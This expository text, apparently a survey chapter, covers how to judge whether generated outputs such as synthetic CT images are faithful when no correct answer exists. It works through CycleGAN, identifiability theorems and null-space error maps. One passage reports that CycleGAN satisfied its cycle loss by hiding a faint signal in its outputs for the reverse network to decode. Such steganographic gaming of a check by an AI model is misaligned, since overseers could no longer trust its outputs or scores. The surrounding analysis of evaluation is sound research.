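# Verifying that generated outputs are faithful when no correct answer is available for comparison

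## What faithfulness means and what can be checked without a correct answer

A synthetic CT is an image that software generates from a magnetic resonance (MR) scan to replace an X-ray computed tomography (CT) scan of the same person. In radiotherapy, doctors outline the tumour on the MR scan because it shows soft tissue well, but planning software needs the electron density of each tissue, which CT supplies, to calculate the radiation dose. If software can generate the CT image from the MR scan, the patient needs only one scan. *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology* reports that MR-only radiotherapy for prostate cancer has entered routine use at several institutions, and *A Review of the Australian MRI Linac Program* mentions two multi-centre trials of such planning with over 200 patients.

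*Clinical implementation of patient-specific quality assurance for synthetic computed tomography* (Nella, Tanadini-Lang and Dal Bello, 2025) reports that the software at University Hospital Zurich generates a closed skull for patients whose skull is still open after brain surgery. The hospital therefore excludes these patients from MR-only planning and sends them for a real CT. While introducing the method, it also took CTs of the other patients. Routine MR-only treatment is meant to avoid the real CT, so there is none to compare against, and a wrongly closed skull looks like any normal skull. *Phantom benchmarking for quality assurance of synthetic computed tomography* (Axer, Brand and colleagues, 2026) identifies the missing CT as a common limitation of current checks and adds that there is no consensus standard for checking synthetic CT.

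Checking a synthetic CT against the original MR scan is of limited help because bone and air both appear dark on MR. In *Synthetic CT artifacts in MR‐only brain radiotherapy*, Lee, Ayan and colleagues (2026) examined 25 synthetic CTs made with an older method that relies on an atlas of normal anatomy. They found errors at the boundaries between tissue, bone and air in 16 of them, including air cavities near the sinuses that the software had filled with bone. They could count these errors only because every patient had also had an ordinary CT.

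The same difficulty arises whenever nobody has a reference output, meaning a known correct output, for the input given to a generative model. Such a model is a program trained on examples to produce images, text or other data, and its task may be to restore a photograph, translate a sentence or summarise a long record. Some things can still be checked in all these cases, but they are easily mistaken for what the user wants to know, which is whether the output is faithful.

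### Four properties of an output

An output is faithful if it keeps the content of its input that matters for the use and adds nothing that the input does not support. The literature usually calls unsupported additions hallucination or confabulation. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025) found that some writers on medical imaging apply these words only to added structures, while others include removed ones. The paper uses the narrow sense and classes the omission of a real lesion as general error. That may be a sensible way to sort mistakes by cause, but faithfulness has to cover omission as well as invention, because a missing tumour harms a patient as surely as an extra one. The two can also occur in the same error, as in the closed skull, where adding bone removed a gap.

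*On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024) defines a text output as factually consistent if every factual element in it can be traced back to the source. Its examples come from travel bookings. In one, the output changes a total of 1,078.84 Canadian dollars to 899.50, which contradicts the source. In another, the source describes a property within walking distance of the beach, and the output adds a farmers' market there every Saturday morning, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. The addition is unfaithful even if the market exists, because faithfulness depends on whether the input supports the output.

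Realism is how closely outputs, as a group, resemble genuine examples of the target kind. Checking it requires a collection of genuine examples but no reference outputs. However, group resemblance is weak evidence about any single output. Generators of material microstructure can reproduce the statistics of real pores, but *SF-Flow* (2026) points out that matching statistics does not establish that an image corresponds to the map it came from. Xia and colleagues show a brain PET scan (an image of glucose uptake) that a model generated from an MR scan. The PET scan looks real but shows falsely raised uptake in a region where that error could lead to a misdiagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. *TransNSNet* (2026), which presents a system for generating PET images from CT, accordingly treats a plausible image as a technical product whose correctness for individual lesions still needs separate evaluation.

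The input is recoverable if a reverse map can reconstruct it from the output. Checking this doesn't require a reference output. Recoverability guarantees that the output carries the information in some form, but not that a reader will take the right information from it. For example, suppose a program copies medical reports but swaps "left" and "right" throughout. Swapping the words again restores every original perfectly, but a surgeon who relied on a copy would be sent to the wrong side.

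Checking data consistency requires knowing the measurement process, A, which turns the true object into the recorded data, for example by blurring or partial scanning. An output is data-consistent if applying A to it gives the data the instrument recorded.

An output can have all three of these properties and still be unfaithful. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) shows an abdominal CT that a model sharpened from a version with a quarter of the resolution, adding two loops of bowel that the patient did not have. The error is evident only beside the full-resolution original. The paper's example concerns appearance, but simple arithmetic shows how such an image could have all three properties. Let A average every four neighbouring pixels into one. Where the patient has uniform tissue with values 40, 40, 40 and 40, the recorded value is 40. A generated patch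 with values 10, 70, 10 and 70 also averages to 40. Over many such patches, the brighter pixels can trace the wall of a bowel loop while the darker ones cancel it in the average. Averaging the output then returns the recorded image exactly, so the output is data-consistent. The same averaging serves as the reverse map, so the input is also recoverable. If the model has learned from genuine CTs to draw bowel convincingly, the image is also realistic, even though the patient does not have these loops.

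Such errors are worse than clumsy ones in that users are less likely to notice them. Granstedt and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration reserve the word "hallucination" for errors plausible enough to escape the user. They argue that a device that makes fewer serious errors could still lead to worse outcomes if clinicians no longer catch the ones it makes. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) similarly distinguishes artefacts that a viewer can often spot in the output alone from plausible details that conflict with the true image. Its evaluation finds these details by comparing the output with the ground truth, which is unavailable in ordinary use.

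### Paired and unpaired data

Paired data match each input with its correct output, such as MR and CT scans of the same people in the same position. Unpaired data consist of a collection of inputs and a separate collection of target examples, with no information about which belongs with which. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, give the example of Monet's paintings and landscape photographs from Flickr. Both are plentiful, but there are no photographs of what Monet saw as he painted in 1873 to pair with his paintings.

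Having no pairs for training is a different problem from having no reference for the case in hand. Reiazi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Development and implementation of an MRI‐only simulation, planning, and treatment workflow*, designed a prostate pathway that doesn't require a CT, and tested its dose calculations on nine men who had one. Those nine pairs are good evidence about similar patients. But the next man has only an MR scan, so whoever plans his treatment must infer from the earlier cases that his generated image is right. The inference weakens the more he differs from those patients, and it fails for the open skull.

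### The CycleGAN objective

Zhu and colleagues' method, CycleGAN, turns realism and recoverability into quantities that a computer can optimise, and so shows exactly what the two demand. It trains four neural networks together. F maps inputs x to outputs in the target domain, G maps target examples y back to the input domain, and two discriminators, $D_Y$ and $D_X$, learn to tell generated examples from genuine ones. (The lettering follows Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*; the original paper has F and G the other way round.)

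The adversarial loss comes first. $D_Y$ receives an image, either a genuine y or a generated F(x), and returns a number between 0 and 1, high if the image appears genuine. Averaged over both collections, the loss is

$$L_{adv}(F, D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_Y(F(x)))]$$

Training adjusts $D_Y$ to raise this quantity and F to lower it. A discriminator that gives 0.9 to genuine images and 0.1 to generated ones scores about −0.21. If F improves until the discriminator can do no better than answer 0.5 every time, the score falls to about −1.39. An identical loss links G with $D_X$. (In practice Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable.)

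Next comes the cycle loss. The system sends x forward through F and back through G, and compares the result with x pixel by pixel, adding up the absolute differences. It does the same for y in the other direction:

$$L_{cyc}(F, G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\|G(F(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\|F(G(y)) - y\|_1$$

The full objective adds these together, with a weight λ on the cycle term, which Zhu and colleagues set to 10:

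$$\min_{F,G}\ \max_{D_X,D_Y}\ L_{adv}(F, D_Y) + L_{adv}(G, D_X) + \lambda L_{cyc}(F, G)$$

The recipe is still current: *Paired and Unpaired Image to Image Translation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) restates the same sum.

The adversarial term rewards outputs that could have come from the target collection. $D_Y$ does not receive the input x, so it cannot penalise a flawless CT of a different person. Its standard of realism also depends on the target collection, so if that collection contains only healthy brains, a brain with a tumour counts as unrealistic. The cycle term rewards pairs of maps that undo each other. It compares x with the reconstruction but does not check F(x), the only image the user will see. F could satisfy this term by encoding a faint signal in its output for G to decode, and Chu and colleagues found that CycleGAN did this.

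Even together, the adversarial loss and the cycle loss don't ensure that each output is correct for its input. If F gives each patient a perfect CT of a different patient, using every CT once, and G reverses the exchange, the outputs as a group are exactly as realistic as real CTs and every input is recovered intact. Neither loss penalizes this kind of distribution-preserving rearrangement. Zhu and colleagues recognized the problem for the adversarial loss, writing that infinitely many mappings induce the same distribution of outputs. The cycle loss they introduced does reduce the number of possible mappings, but the objective never compares the output for an input x with the correct y for that x.

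With paired data, the loss could penalize an output F(x) that doesn't match its input x. The simplest such loss is the pixel difference between F(x) and the y paired with x. Another option is a discriminator that receives x and the output together, so it can detect when they don't match. Both require paired data, and people turned to CycleGAN because they didn't have any.

### Training on a criterion and testing with it

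A criterion can be used in training, where an algorithm adjusts the model to improve the score, or in evaluation, where somebody computes the score afterwards and draws a conclusion from it. Cycle consistency is used in both, and in evaluation it is called the round-trip test.

A high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness if the model was trained to raise that score, because it would then probably have scored well whether or not it was faithful. Suppose a faithful translator passes a round-trip test 95 per cent of the time, and an unfaithful one, trained in some other way, passes 20 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the probability of faithfulness to 83 per cent. If the unfaithful translator had instead been trained on cycle consistency and passed 90 per cent of the time, a pass would raise the probability to only 51 per cent. A failure would still show that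 something had gone wrong, because the system would have failed at the task it was trained to do.

Testing on new inputs does not solve this problem. It guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but a model that has learned to reconstruct images after a round trip can also do so with new ones, even if its translations are wrong. Zhu and colleagues observed that their reconstructions were often close to the originals, both in training and at test time. To check the translations themselves, they used Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with matching label maps that mark each pixel as road, building, tree and so on. They trained CycleGAN without the matches, then used them for scoring. When translating photographs to label maps, CycleGAN labelled 58 per cent of pixels correctly. A system of the same architecture trained on the matched pairs scored 85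 per cent, and a version trained on the cycle loss alone scored 10 per cent.

Checks vary in how independent they are of training. In another test, people saw a real aerial photograph beside one that CycleGAN had generated from a map, and picked the generated one as real in 26.8 per cent of trials. These judges had no part in the training, so they are a better guide than the discriminator, but they were judging realism, the same property that the discriminator had trained F to achieve. A stronger check measures a different property. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, used a separate classifier to detect tumours in the translated brain scans, and compared the translations with true scans that they had withheld. A check can also lose its independence during model selection. A team that trains twenty models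 and keeps the one with the best round-trip score has optimised that score, even if it never appeared in the loss.

### Faithful for what?

The definition of faithfulness refers to the content that matters for the use, so the same change can be an error in one use and harmless in another. When Zhu and colleagues turned Monet's paintings into photographs, daytime scenes often came out as sunsets because neither of the two losses favoured one over the other. They added another term to preserve the colours. The sunset is harmless to someone who wants an attractive picture, but it is an error for someone who wants to know what time of day Monet was painting. In the Cityscapes task, the system sometimes swapped the labels for tree and building. This also changes only the colours if the label map is viewed as a picture, but the swap is an error because the colours are the map's entire content.

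de Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari (2019), in *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation*, built a small experiment in which nothing but the use varies. One collection of images had handwritten 0s on the left and 1s on the right, and the other had 1s on the left and 0s on the right. A user might want each digit changed into the other and left in its place, or might want the digit kept and moved across. The two collections are the same in both tasks, so CycleGAN has no way to tell which one the user has in mind, and it learned the same mapping each time. Scored on the first task it was right 99.9 per cent of the time. Scored on the second it was right 0 per cent of the time.

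An image can be faithful enough for one purpose without being realistic. As a check on their synthetic CTs, Nella and colleagues recalculated pelvic doses on a crude map with only four densities, for air, fat, soft tissue and bone. The mean dose to the target stayed within 2 per cent of the synthetic CT's figure. Reiazi and colleagues compared a similar map, with one average density per organ, against real CTs, and over 95 per cent of points agreed in dose under their criteria. Such a map would be useless to a radiologist looking for a small lesion in the bone, so a claim that an image is faithful is incomplete unless it names a use.

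Evidence of how well the available checks work therefore has to come from other sources. Mathematicians have proved what checks of realism, recoverability and data consistency cannot settle. Some researchers have withheld the correct answers during training and then used them to score the outputs, while others have built automatic detectors of invented content or shown outputs to expert readers and users. Further evidence comes from physicists, translators, doctors and software testers, who had to judge results without a known answer long before generative models existed.

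## Why realism and reversibility do not fix the right translation

The exchange of patients described above, in which everyone receives a perfect CT of somebody else, is an instance of a short theorem. Let g be the correct map, which takes each input x to its correct output g(x). Assume that g is invertible and turns the distribution of inputs into the distribution of genuine target examples, so that the correct translation passes both checks. Let m be an invertible map that rearranges individual inputs but leaves their overall distribution unchanged (a measure-preserving automorphism).

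Suppose a system has learned F(x) = g(m(x)), which swaps each input for another and then translates that other input correctly. Its reverse map is G(y) = m⁻¹(g⁻¹(y)).

The outputs are realistic because m(x) has the same distribution as x, so g(m(x)) has the same distribution as g(x), which is the target distribution. Even an ideal discriminator can do no better than chance. The same argument applies in reverse to G.

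The inputs are also recoverable, because

$$G(F(x)) = m^{-1}(g^{-1}(g(m(x)))) = m^{-1}(m(x)) = x$$

and F(G(y)) = y in the same way. The cycle loss is exactly zero in both directions. But g sends different inputs to different outputs, so F(x) differs from g(x) for every x that m moves.

*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ. The map m(x) = 2μ − x reflects every value about the mean, and because the bell curve is symmetric, the distribution stays the same. Suppose brightness values are normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, and the correct map is g(x) = 2x + 50. An input of 130 should give 310. A system that reflects the input before applying g turns 130 into 70 and outputs 190. Over the whole collection, its outputs have mean 250 and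 standard deviation 30, exactly as the correct ones do, and its reverse map takes 190 back to 130. Yet it translates only the input 100 correctly.

### A worked example with tumours

Suppose that 70 per cent of the scans in each domain are healthy and 30 per cent show a tumour. Given 1,000 inputs, m swaps each of the 300 tumour scans with a different healthy scan and leaves the other 400 healthy scans alone. The outputs then contain 700 healthy scans and 300 with tumours, the same mix as the target domain. Applying m a second time reverses the swap and recovers every input. The adversarial loss therefore reaches its best possible value (zero, if it is measured as the distance between the two distributions), and the cycle loss is zero. Yet 60 per cent of the outputs show the wrong condition, because all 300 patients with tumours get healthy images and 300 healthy patients get images with tumours.

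Realism does put a ceiling on the damage. Let a be the share of healthy inputs that come out with a tumour, and b the share of tumour inputs that come out healthy. For the mix to stay at 70/30, the two flows have to balance:

$$0.7a = 0.3b$$

Since b cannot exceed 1, the worst case is the one above. In general, if the rarer label has share p, at most 2p of the scans can have the wrong label. With a tumour rate of 1 per cent, at most 2 per cent of the scans can be wrong, but that is enough to miss every tumour. If the rates differ between the two collections, as they did in Cohen and colleagues' tumour experiment, even the correct map fails the realism check.

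### How many solutions there are

One might hope that rearrangements are only one odd way of fooling the two losses. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, prove that they account for all the exact solutions. Suppose that two systems, (F, G) and (F′, G′), both achieve zero loss, and define φ(x) = G(F′(x)). F′ carries the input distribution to the target distribution and G carries it back, so φ is a distribution-preserving rearrangement. And since F and G undo each other,

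$$F(\varphi(x)) = F(G(F'(x))) = F'(x)$$

Any two perfect solutions therefore differ by exactly one rearrangement of the inputs, and there are as many perfect solutions as rearrangements. The loss is the same for all of them, so it can't be used to choose between them.

There are usually infinitely many ways to rearrange the images without changing their distribution. If the images vary continuously in anything, such as lighting or the size of an object, one can divide the range of variation into pieces of equal probability and swap the pieces. Such swaps may jump abruptly from one image to the next, however, and it is doubtful that a neural network could learn them. Moriakov and colleagues therefore look for smooth rearrangements. They assume that a smooth, invertible generator can produce the images from lists of normally distributed numbers, called latent codes. Rotating the codes leaves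 their distribution unchanged, as a round cloud of points looks the same from every angle. Each rotation therefore gives a smooth rearrangement, which replaces every image with the one generated from its rotated code. They take the success of Glow, an invertible image generator from 2018, as a sign that natural images fit this assumption well enough. de Bézenac and colleagues use the same rotation to construct an infinite family of solutions for any two continuous distributions.

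Networks can learn such maps in practice. Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into itself. Leaving every image unchanged would have been a perfect answer, but when they ran a separate classifier on the outputs, they found that the network had learned something close to a fixed permutation of the digits, turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s, for example. They suggest that the network may encode which digit an image shows separately from the style of the handwriting. If so, any of the 3,628,800 permutations of the ten digits preserves the distribution, provided the digits are equally common, as they nearly are in MNIST.

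### What the identity loss repairs

The term that Zhu and colleagues added to keep colours stable is known as the identity loss. Moriakov and colleagues analyse a form that penalises the average difference between each image and its own translation, with a weight α:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_x\|F(x) - x\| + \mathbb{E}_y\|G(y) - y\|\right)$$

This breaks the tie between solutions, since it favours maps that change little. What matters is how strongly it does so. If a rearrangement φ comes before F, the forward part of the penalty satisfies

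$$\mathbb{E}_x\|F(\varphi(x)) - x\| \le \mathbb{E}_x\|F(\varphi(x)) - \varphi(x)\| + \mathbb{E}_x\|\varphi(x) - x\| = \mathbb{E}_x\|F(x) - x\| + \mathbb{E}_x\|\varphi(x) - x\|$$

The inequality follows from the triangle inequality, and the equality holds because φ(x) has the same distribution as x. So the penalty rises by no more than the average distance that φ moves an image. Moriakov and colleagues give a bound of the same form for the complete loss.

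In translation from MR to CT, the correct map changes nearly every pixel, so it already incurs a large penalty. A rearrangement that removes a tumour covering 1 per cent of the image adds very little to that penalty. The user cannot fix this by increasing α, because doing so also increases the penalty on the changes that turn an MR scan into a CT.

An experiment on brain scans shows the benefit of the identity loss and its limits. Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate between T1 and FLAIR, two types of MR scan that show tissue with different contrast. Brains are roughly symmetrical, so flipping every image from left to right should roughly preserve the distribution of images. Without the identity loss, the trained system had a test loss of 0.83, and flipping its outputs raised this only to 1.01. But the flip reduced the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy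 against the true scan, from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels, about a sevenfold increase in squared error. With an identity weight of 10, flipping the outputs raised the loss from 0.46 to 2.31, making the flip easy to detect. The translations hardly improved, scoring 24.6 decibels at that weight, 24.0 at a weight of 20 and 24.6 at 40. Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN to translate between substantially different kinds of image in critical tasks such as medical imaging.

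### Making the reversal exact

CycleGAN's reconstructions are only approximate, but making them exact would not ensure that the translations are right. *AlignFlow* (Grover, Chute and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built from normalizing flows, networks in which every step is exactly invertible. One flow converts an image into a latent code, and a second converts the code into an image of the other domain. The reverse translation runs the same steps backwards, so the cycle loss is zero for any setting of the network's parameters, including the random ones it has before training. A perfect round trip by such a system is therefore no evidence that its translations are right.

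Grover and colleagues' results show that perfectly reversible models can still differ in accuracy. They trained three such versions and scored them against correct outputs that they had withheld. The mean squared error in one direction ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 on photographs of building façades and their label maps, and from 0.11 to 0.26 on Cityscapes. They also prove that the map need not be unique when the flows are trained only to maximize the probability of the observed data. The entries of a normally distributed code are interchangeable, so shuffling them between the two flows leaves the probability of each collection unchanged but changes which output goes with which input.

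Another way to tighten reversibility is to use a single network that is its own inverse. *One-to-one Mapping for Unpaired Image-to-image Translation* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a way to reach the unique target for each input. Its proof establishes that different inputs get different outputs, but g(m(x)) also has that property. One can even build a self-inverse function from g(m(x)) by applying it to members of the input domain and its inverse to members of the target domain. The self-inverse condition therefore does not rule out any rearrangement. The paper reports better results than CycleGAN, but the design also halves the number of parameters and doubles the examples available to the network, and either change could improve results without determining which map is correct.

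### The appeal to simplicity

The usual explanation for why CycleGAN can find a useful map among infinitely many perfect solutions is that neural networks favour simple maps, and the correct map tends to be simpler than its rearrangements. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2018) developed this idea in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*. According to de Bézenac and colleagues, the paper showed that networks of minimal complexity, a notion related to the number of layers, find maps that preserve meaning, and that few such maps exist.

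Grover and colleagues found that their system translated poorly when they trained it only to assign high probability to the data, and better when they added discriminators. They suggest that adversarial training is less likely to lead to a wrong solution. Their results for façades and maps support this. On Cityscapes, however, training with discriminators alone did about as badly as training without them (0.257 against 0.253 in one direction), and only training with both objectives did well.

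de Bézenac and colleagues identify a more specific preference, for maps that move the data as little as possible. Many image translators are residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. If the initial weights are small, so are the corrections, and the network starts out close to leaving the image unchanged. To test whether this matters, they took a toy problem that CycleGAN solved and increased the scale of the initial weights from 0.01 to 1. The network no longer found the right pairing, and over five runs both the average error and its variability grew with the scale, although neither the data nor the losses had changed.

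The two experiments by Moriakov and colleagues fit this account. The network that permuted the digits had no skip connections, which are shortcuts that carry the image past some of the layers. The networks for brain scans had skip connections and kept left and right in place even when the loss did little to enforce this. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the two tasks differ in many other ways.

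Neither a preference for simple maps nor a preference for small movements guarantees the correct translation. In the Gaussian example above, the correct map is 2x + 50 and the rearranged one is 450 − 2x. Both are straight lines, so a preference for fewer layers or parameters cannot separate them. A preference for small movements can separate maps, but it can favor the wrong one. When de Bézenac and colleagues shifted a cloud of points, CycleGAN matched the points correctly. When they shifted and rotated it, CycleGAN again learned a map that moved the points little, but it matched them incorrectly. In synthetic CT, too, the correct map isn't the one that changes brightness least, because bone is dark on MR and bright on CT.

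De Bézenac and colleagues make the preference explicit using optimal transport. They choose a cost c(x, y) for turning x into y, then look for the map with the lowest average cost among those that match the target distribution. If the cost is a strictly convex function of the difference x − y, such as the squared distance, exactly one such map exists for continuous distributions. That map is the right one only if the cost suits the task. CycleGAN always failed on the digit task, which was to move a 0 or a 1 across the image without changing the digit. Their method succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time, after they used a classifier to find the features that encode position and set the cost of changing those features to zero. The classifier supplied information about the task that the two collections of images did not contain.

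### Matching within groups

A more general way to supply information is to divide both collections into corresponding groups. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, require one map to match the distributions separately within every group. The insight behind their theorem is that a rearrangement preserving every group's distribution becomes less likely to exist as the number of groups grows. When no such rearrangement exists, only the correct map meets the requirement.

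Suppose the scans come from two clinics of equal size. At the first, 90 per cent of patients are healthy and 10 per cent have a tumour, and at the second the proportions are reversed, so half of the pooled scans are healthy. A system could add a tumour to every healthy scan and remove the tumour from every other scan without changing this pooled proportion. Within the first clinic, however, the share of healthy scans would fall from 90 to 10 per cent, and a discriminator that receives only that clinic's scans would detect the change.

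The groups also rule out partial exchanges. Assume that healthy scans look alike at both clinics, as do tumour scans, so that the clinics differ only in their proportions. The map sees the scan but does not know which clinic it came from, so a and b, the shares of healthy and tumour scans that change label, are the same at both. Keeping each clinic's mix requires

$$0.9a = 0.1b \quad \text{and} \quad 0.1a = 0.9b$$

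The first equation gives b = 9a. Putting this into the second gives 0.1a = 8.1a, so a and b must both be zero. The 70/30 example had only one equation for the same two unknowns, which is why so many exchanges could satisfy it. If both clinics had the same mix, the second equation would repeat the first, and the groups would add no further constraint.

This requires knowing which clinic each scan came from, but not the diagnosis for each scan. However, these two groups only guard against changes to the diagnosis. A map that gives one healthy patient another healthy patient's CT preserves the distributions at both clinics, so excluding it would require further groups that differ in other respects. Shrestha and colleagues consider the main drawback to be that every example in both collections must be assigned to a group. For some scientific data, such as measurements of single cells at various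 stages of development, it is unclear what the groups could be.

### One known pair and a sparse map

An anchor pair, an input together with its known correct output, is useful even without a theorem. In the 70/30 example, one randomly chosen pair has a 60 per cent chance of revealing the exchange, and five pairs have a 99 per cent chance. Rare errors are harder to catch. If tumours occur in 1 per cent of scans and the exchange affects 2 per cent, ten pairs have only an 18 per cent chance of revealing it.

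Shrestha and colleagues prove that a single pair can still determine the whole map if the map also satisfies a condition on its derivatives. The input and output each consist of D numbers, such as the brightness of D pixels. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that shows how strongly each output number responds to each input number. If an entry is zero at every input, that input number has no effect on that output number.

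Their theorem assumes that the correct map g is smooth and invertible, and that the target examples are exactly what g produces from the inputs. It also assumes that the Jacobian of g is sparse in the sense that, for each input number, there is a set of output numbers that all depend on it and have no other input number in common. Suppose the first of three output numbers depends on input numbers 1 and 2, the second on 2 and 3, and the third on 1 and 3. Then only input number 1 affects both the first and third output numbers, and the other two input numbers can be singled out similarly. The condition would fail if every output number depended on every input number. A further technical assumption excludes degenerate cases in which the derivatives hardly vary from one input to another. Finally, the theorem requires at least one exact anchor pair, drawn at random from the data.

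Among all invertible maps that match the target distribution and translate the anchor correctly, the method picks the one whose Jacobian has the fewest non-zero entries on average. Under these assumptions, this map equals g almost everywhere, with probability one.

1. Sparsity restricts the form of the error. A theorem by Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), from *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, implies that the chosen map can differ from g only by a reordering of the input numbers and a separate invertible stretching of each one. Rotations generally blend several numbers together, so this removes the infinite families of solutions built from them.

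2. Matching the distributions leaves a finite list. Each stretching must carry the distribution of one input number onto that of another. In one dimension there are only two smooth, invertible ways to do this: match the values in increasing order, lowest to lowest, or in reverse order, lowest to highest. For a normal distribution matched to itself, these are x and the reflection 2μ − x. With two choices for each of D numbers and D! possible orders, at most 2ᴰ × D! candidates remain, or 48 when D is 3.

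3. The anchor pair eliminates the wrong candidates. To translate the anchor correctly, a candidate's reordering and stretching must leave the anchor input unchanged. A reversal leaves only the median of a distribution unchanged. A reordering leaves an input unchanged only if one of its numbers happens to equal an exact function of another. Both coincidences have probability zero for a randomly drawn anchor, and since the list is finite, the probability that any wrong candidate survives is also zero.

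The single pair is so effective because the first two steps leave only candidates that are wrong almost everywhere. An exchange that affects only 2 per cent of scans is never among them.

The user has to judge whether g is sparse without knowing g. Shrestha and colleagues argue that sparsity is natural for rotations, sharpening and other changes in which each output pixel depends on a small neighbourhood of the input. It seems less safe to assume for synthetic CT, where telling bone from air may require looking at much of the surrounding anatomy. Shrestha and colleagues note that other conditions from the same branch of mathematics could replace sparsity in the first step, but they do not work these out for translation.

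### How the single-anchor method performed

Counting the non-zero derivatives of a large network is too slow during training. Shrestha and colleagues instead slightly change a few random input pixels and penalise the total change in the output. They also had to replace a standard network layer that makes every output pixel depend on the whole image.

With artificial two-dimensional data, a single anchor reduced the translation error (the root-mean-square difference from the correct output) from 0.83 to 0.17. In a test with MNIST digits as the inputs and digits rotated by 90 degrees as the targets, CycleGAN had an error of 0.60 and often changed one digit into another. Shrestha and Fu's group-wise method, with the digit labels as groups, reduced the error to 0.35, and the new method reached 0.20 with one anchor.

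On the same task, neither the sparsity penalty nor the anchor helped without the other. Matching the distributions alone gave an error of 0.50. Adding only the sparsity penalty gave 0.63, and adding only the anchor gave 0.65. This is consistent with the proof, since without sparsity infinitely many maps pass through any one known point, and without an anchor the list still contains wrong candidates. When Shrestha and colleagues repeated the test with five different anchors and less than half the usual training, the error averaged 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.09. They regard this variation as limited, but a user with only one pair can't tell whether that pair happens to give a low error.

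Rotation is also close to an ideal case, since each output pixel depends on exactly one input pixel. A harder task was to turn outline drawings of shoes into rotated photographs. This was scored with LPIPS, which uses a trained network to estimate how different two images look, so lower values mean more alike. With ten anchors the method scored 0.32, against 0.65 for CycleGAN and 0.29 for the group-wise method, which was given the type of shoe for every image. With one anchor it scored only 0.40, no better than the 0.39 of StarGAN-v2, an older translator that used no anchors. Shrestha and colleagues say that up to ten pairs are usually enough for sensible results on images of 128 by 128 pixels. They say one pair does worse than ten because the data satisfy the assumptions only approximately and training doesn't find the exact optimum.

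They also tested the method on human lung-cancer cells, translating between measurements of gene activity and DNA accessibility. These measurements destroy the cell, so it is difficult to take both from the same one. Using one anchor pair with the sparsity penalty clearly outperformed an earlier method, but the anchor added little without the penalty.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and an exact anchor, and Shrestha and colleagues say they have not analysed finite samples or noisy pairs. Pairs can be noisy in medicine, where a patient may move or change between an MR scan and the matching CT. The assumption that g is invertible can also fail, because an instrument may not record everything the output needs to show.

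## What incomplete measurements leave undetermined

An unpaired image translator has only two collections of images to work from. In restoration and reconstruction, the user also knows the measurement process A and can check an output for data consistency. Many wrong outputs fail this check, and how many pass depends on what information A discards.

Suppose an instrument records only the mean of two pixels, which is 5. The true pair is either (9, 1) or (1, 9), and the two are equally common. Both fit the data exactly.

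The null space of A is the set of changes to the object that leave the data unchanged. Here it contains every change that adds an amount to one pixel and subtracts it from the other, such as (8, −8), which turns (1, 9) into (9, 1). An MR scanner measures spatial frequencies, which are roughly the coarse and fine stripes that make up an image. An accelerated scan skips many of these frequencies, so its null space contains any change made only of skipped ones.

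The feasible set contains all realistic objects that fit the data within the noise. The pair (5, 5) also has mean 5, but it never occurs, so the feasible set contains only (9, 1) and (1, 9). The set's diameter is the largest distance between two members, here √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3. The null space depends only on A, whereas the feasible set also depends on which objects count as realistic.

### Checking an output against the data

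Any object can be split into a part that the measurement operator A records and a part in A's null space, which it doesn't record. For example, if A records only the sum of two numbers, the pair (9, 1) splits into (5, 5) and (4, −4), and the second part sums to zero. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) uses this split to separate two kinds of error.

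Suppose a model outputs (10, 2). Its mean is 6 instead of 5, so the recorded part is wrong by (1, 1). Mapping this error requires only the data and A, and subtracting 1 from each pixel corrects it. The corrected output, (9, 1), is data-consistent, but if the true pair is (1, 9), it is still wrong by (8, −8), an error that lies entirely in the null space. Mapping the null-space error requires the true object, so such a map can help compare methods on test cases but cannot check the next patient's scan.

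Bhadra and colleagues made such a comparison using simulated MR scans with a third of the usual data. They trained a U-Net, a common type of image network, on 2,500 images of adult brains. In the example they show from new adult images, the U-Net's reconstruction has visibly less null-space error than those from two methods that learn nothing from other images. On images of children with epilepsy, the U-Net lost this advantage and produced false structures. The children's images also came from different scanners, so age may not explain the whole change.

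The simulated data in Bhadra and colleagues' experiment contained errors that the reconstruction methods did not account for. In one example, all three methods produced a false structure that appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the null-space map. A data-consistency check could also miss such a structure, because an output can agree perfectly with faulty data.

The null-space map also misses some omissions. By definition, it is zero wherever the output has no null-space part, so the output (5, 5) gets a map of all zeros even though that output lacks the contrast between the pixels.

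### The cost of realism

A system designed to produce realistic outputs must choose (9, 1) or (1, 9). Its choice is right half the time and otherwise has a squared error of 8² + 8² = 128, so its expected squared error is 64. The average, (5, 5), is never right, but its squared error is always 4² + 4² = 32. The less realistic output is therefore more accurate on average.

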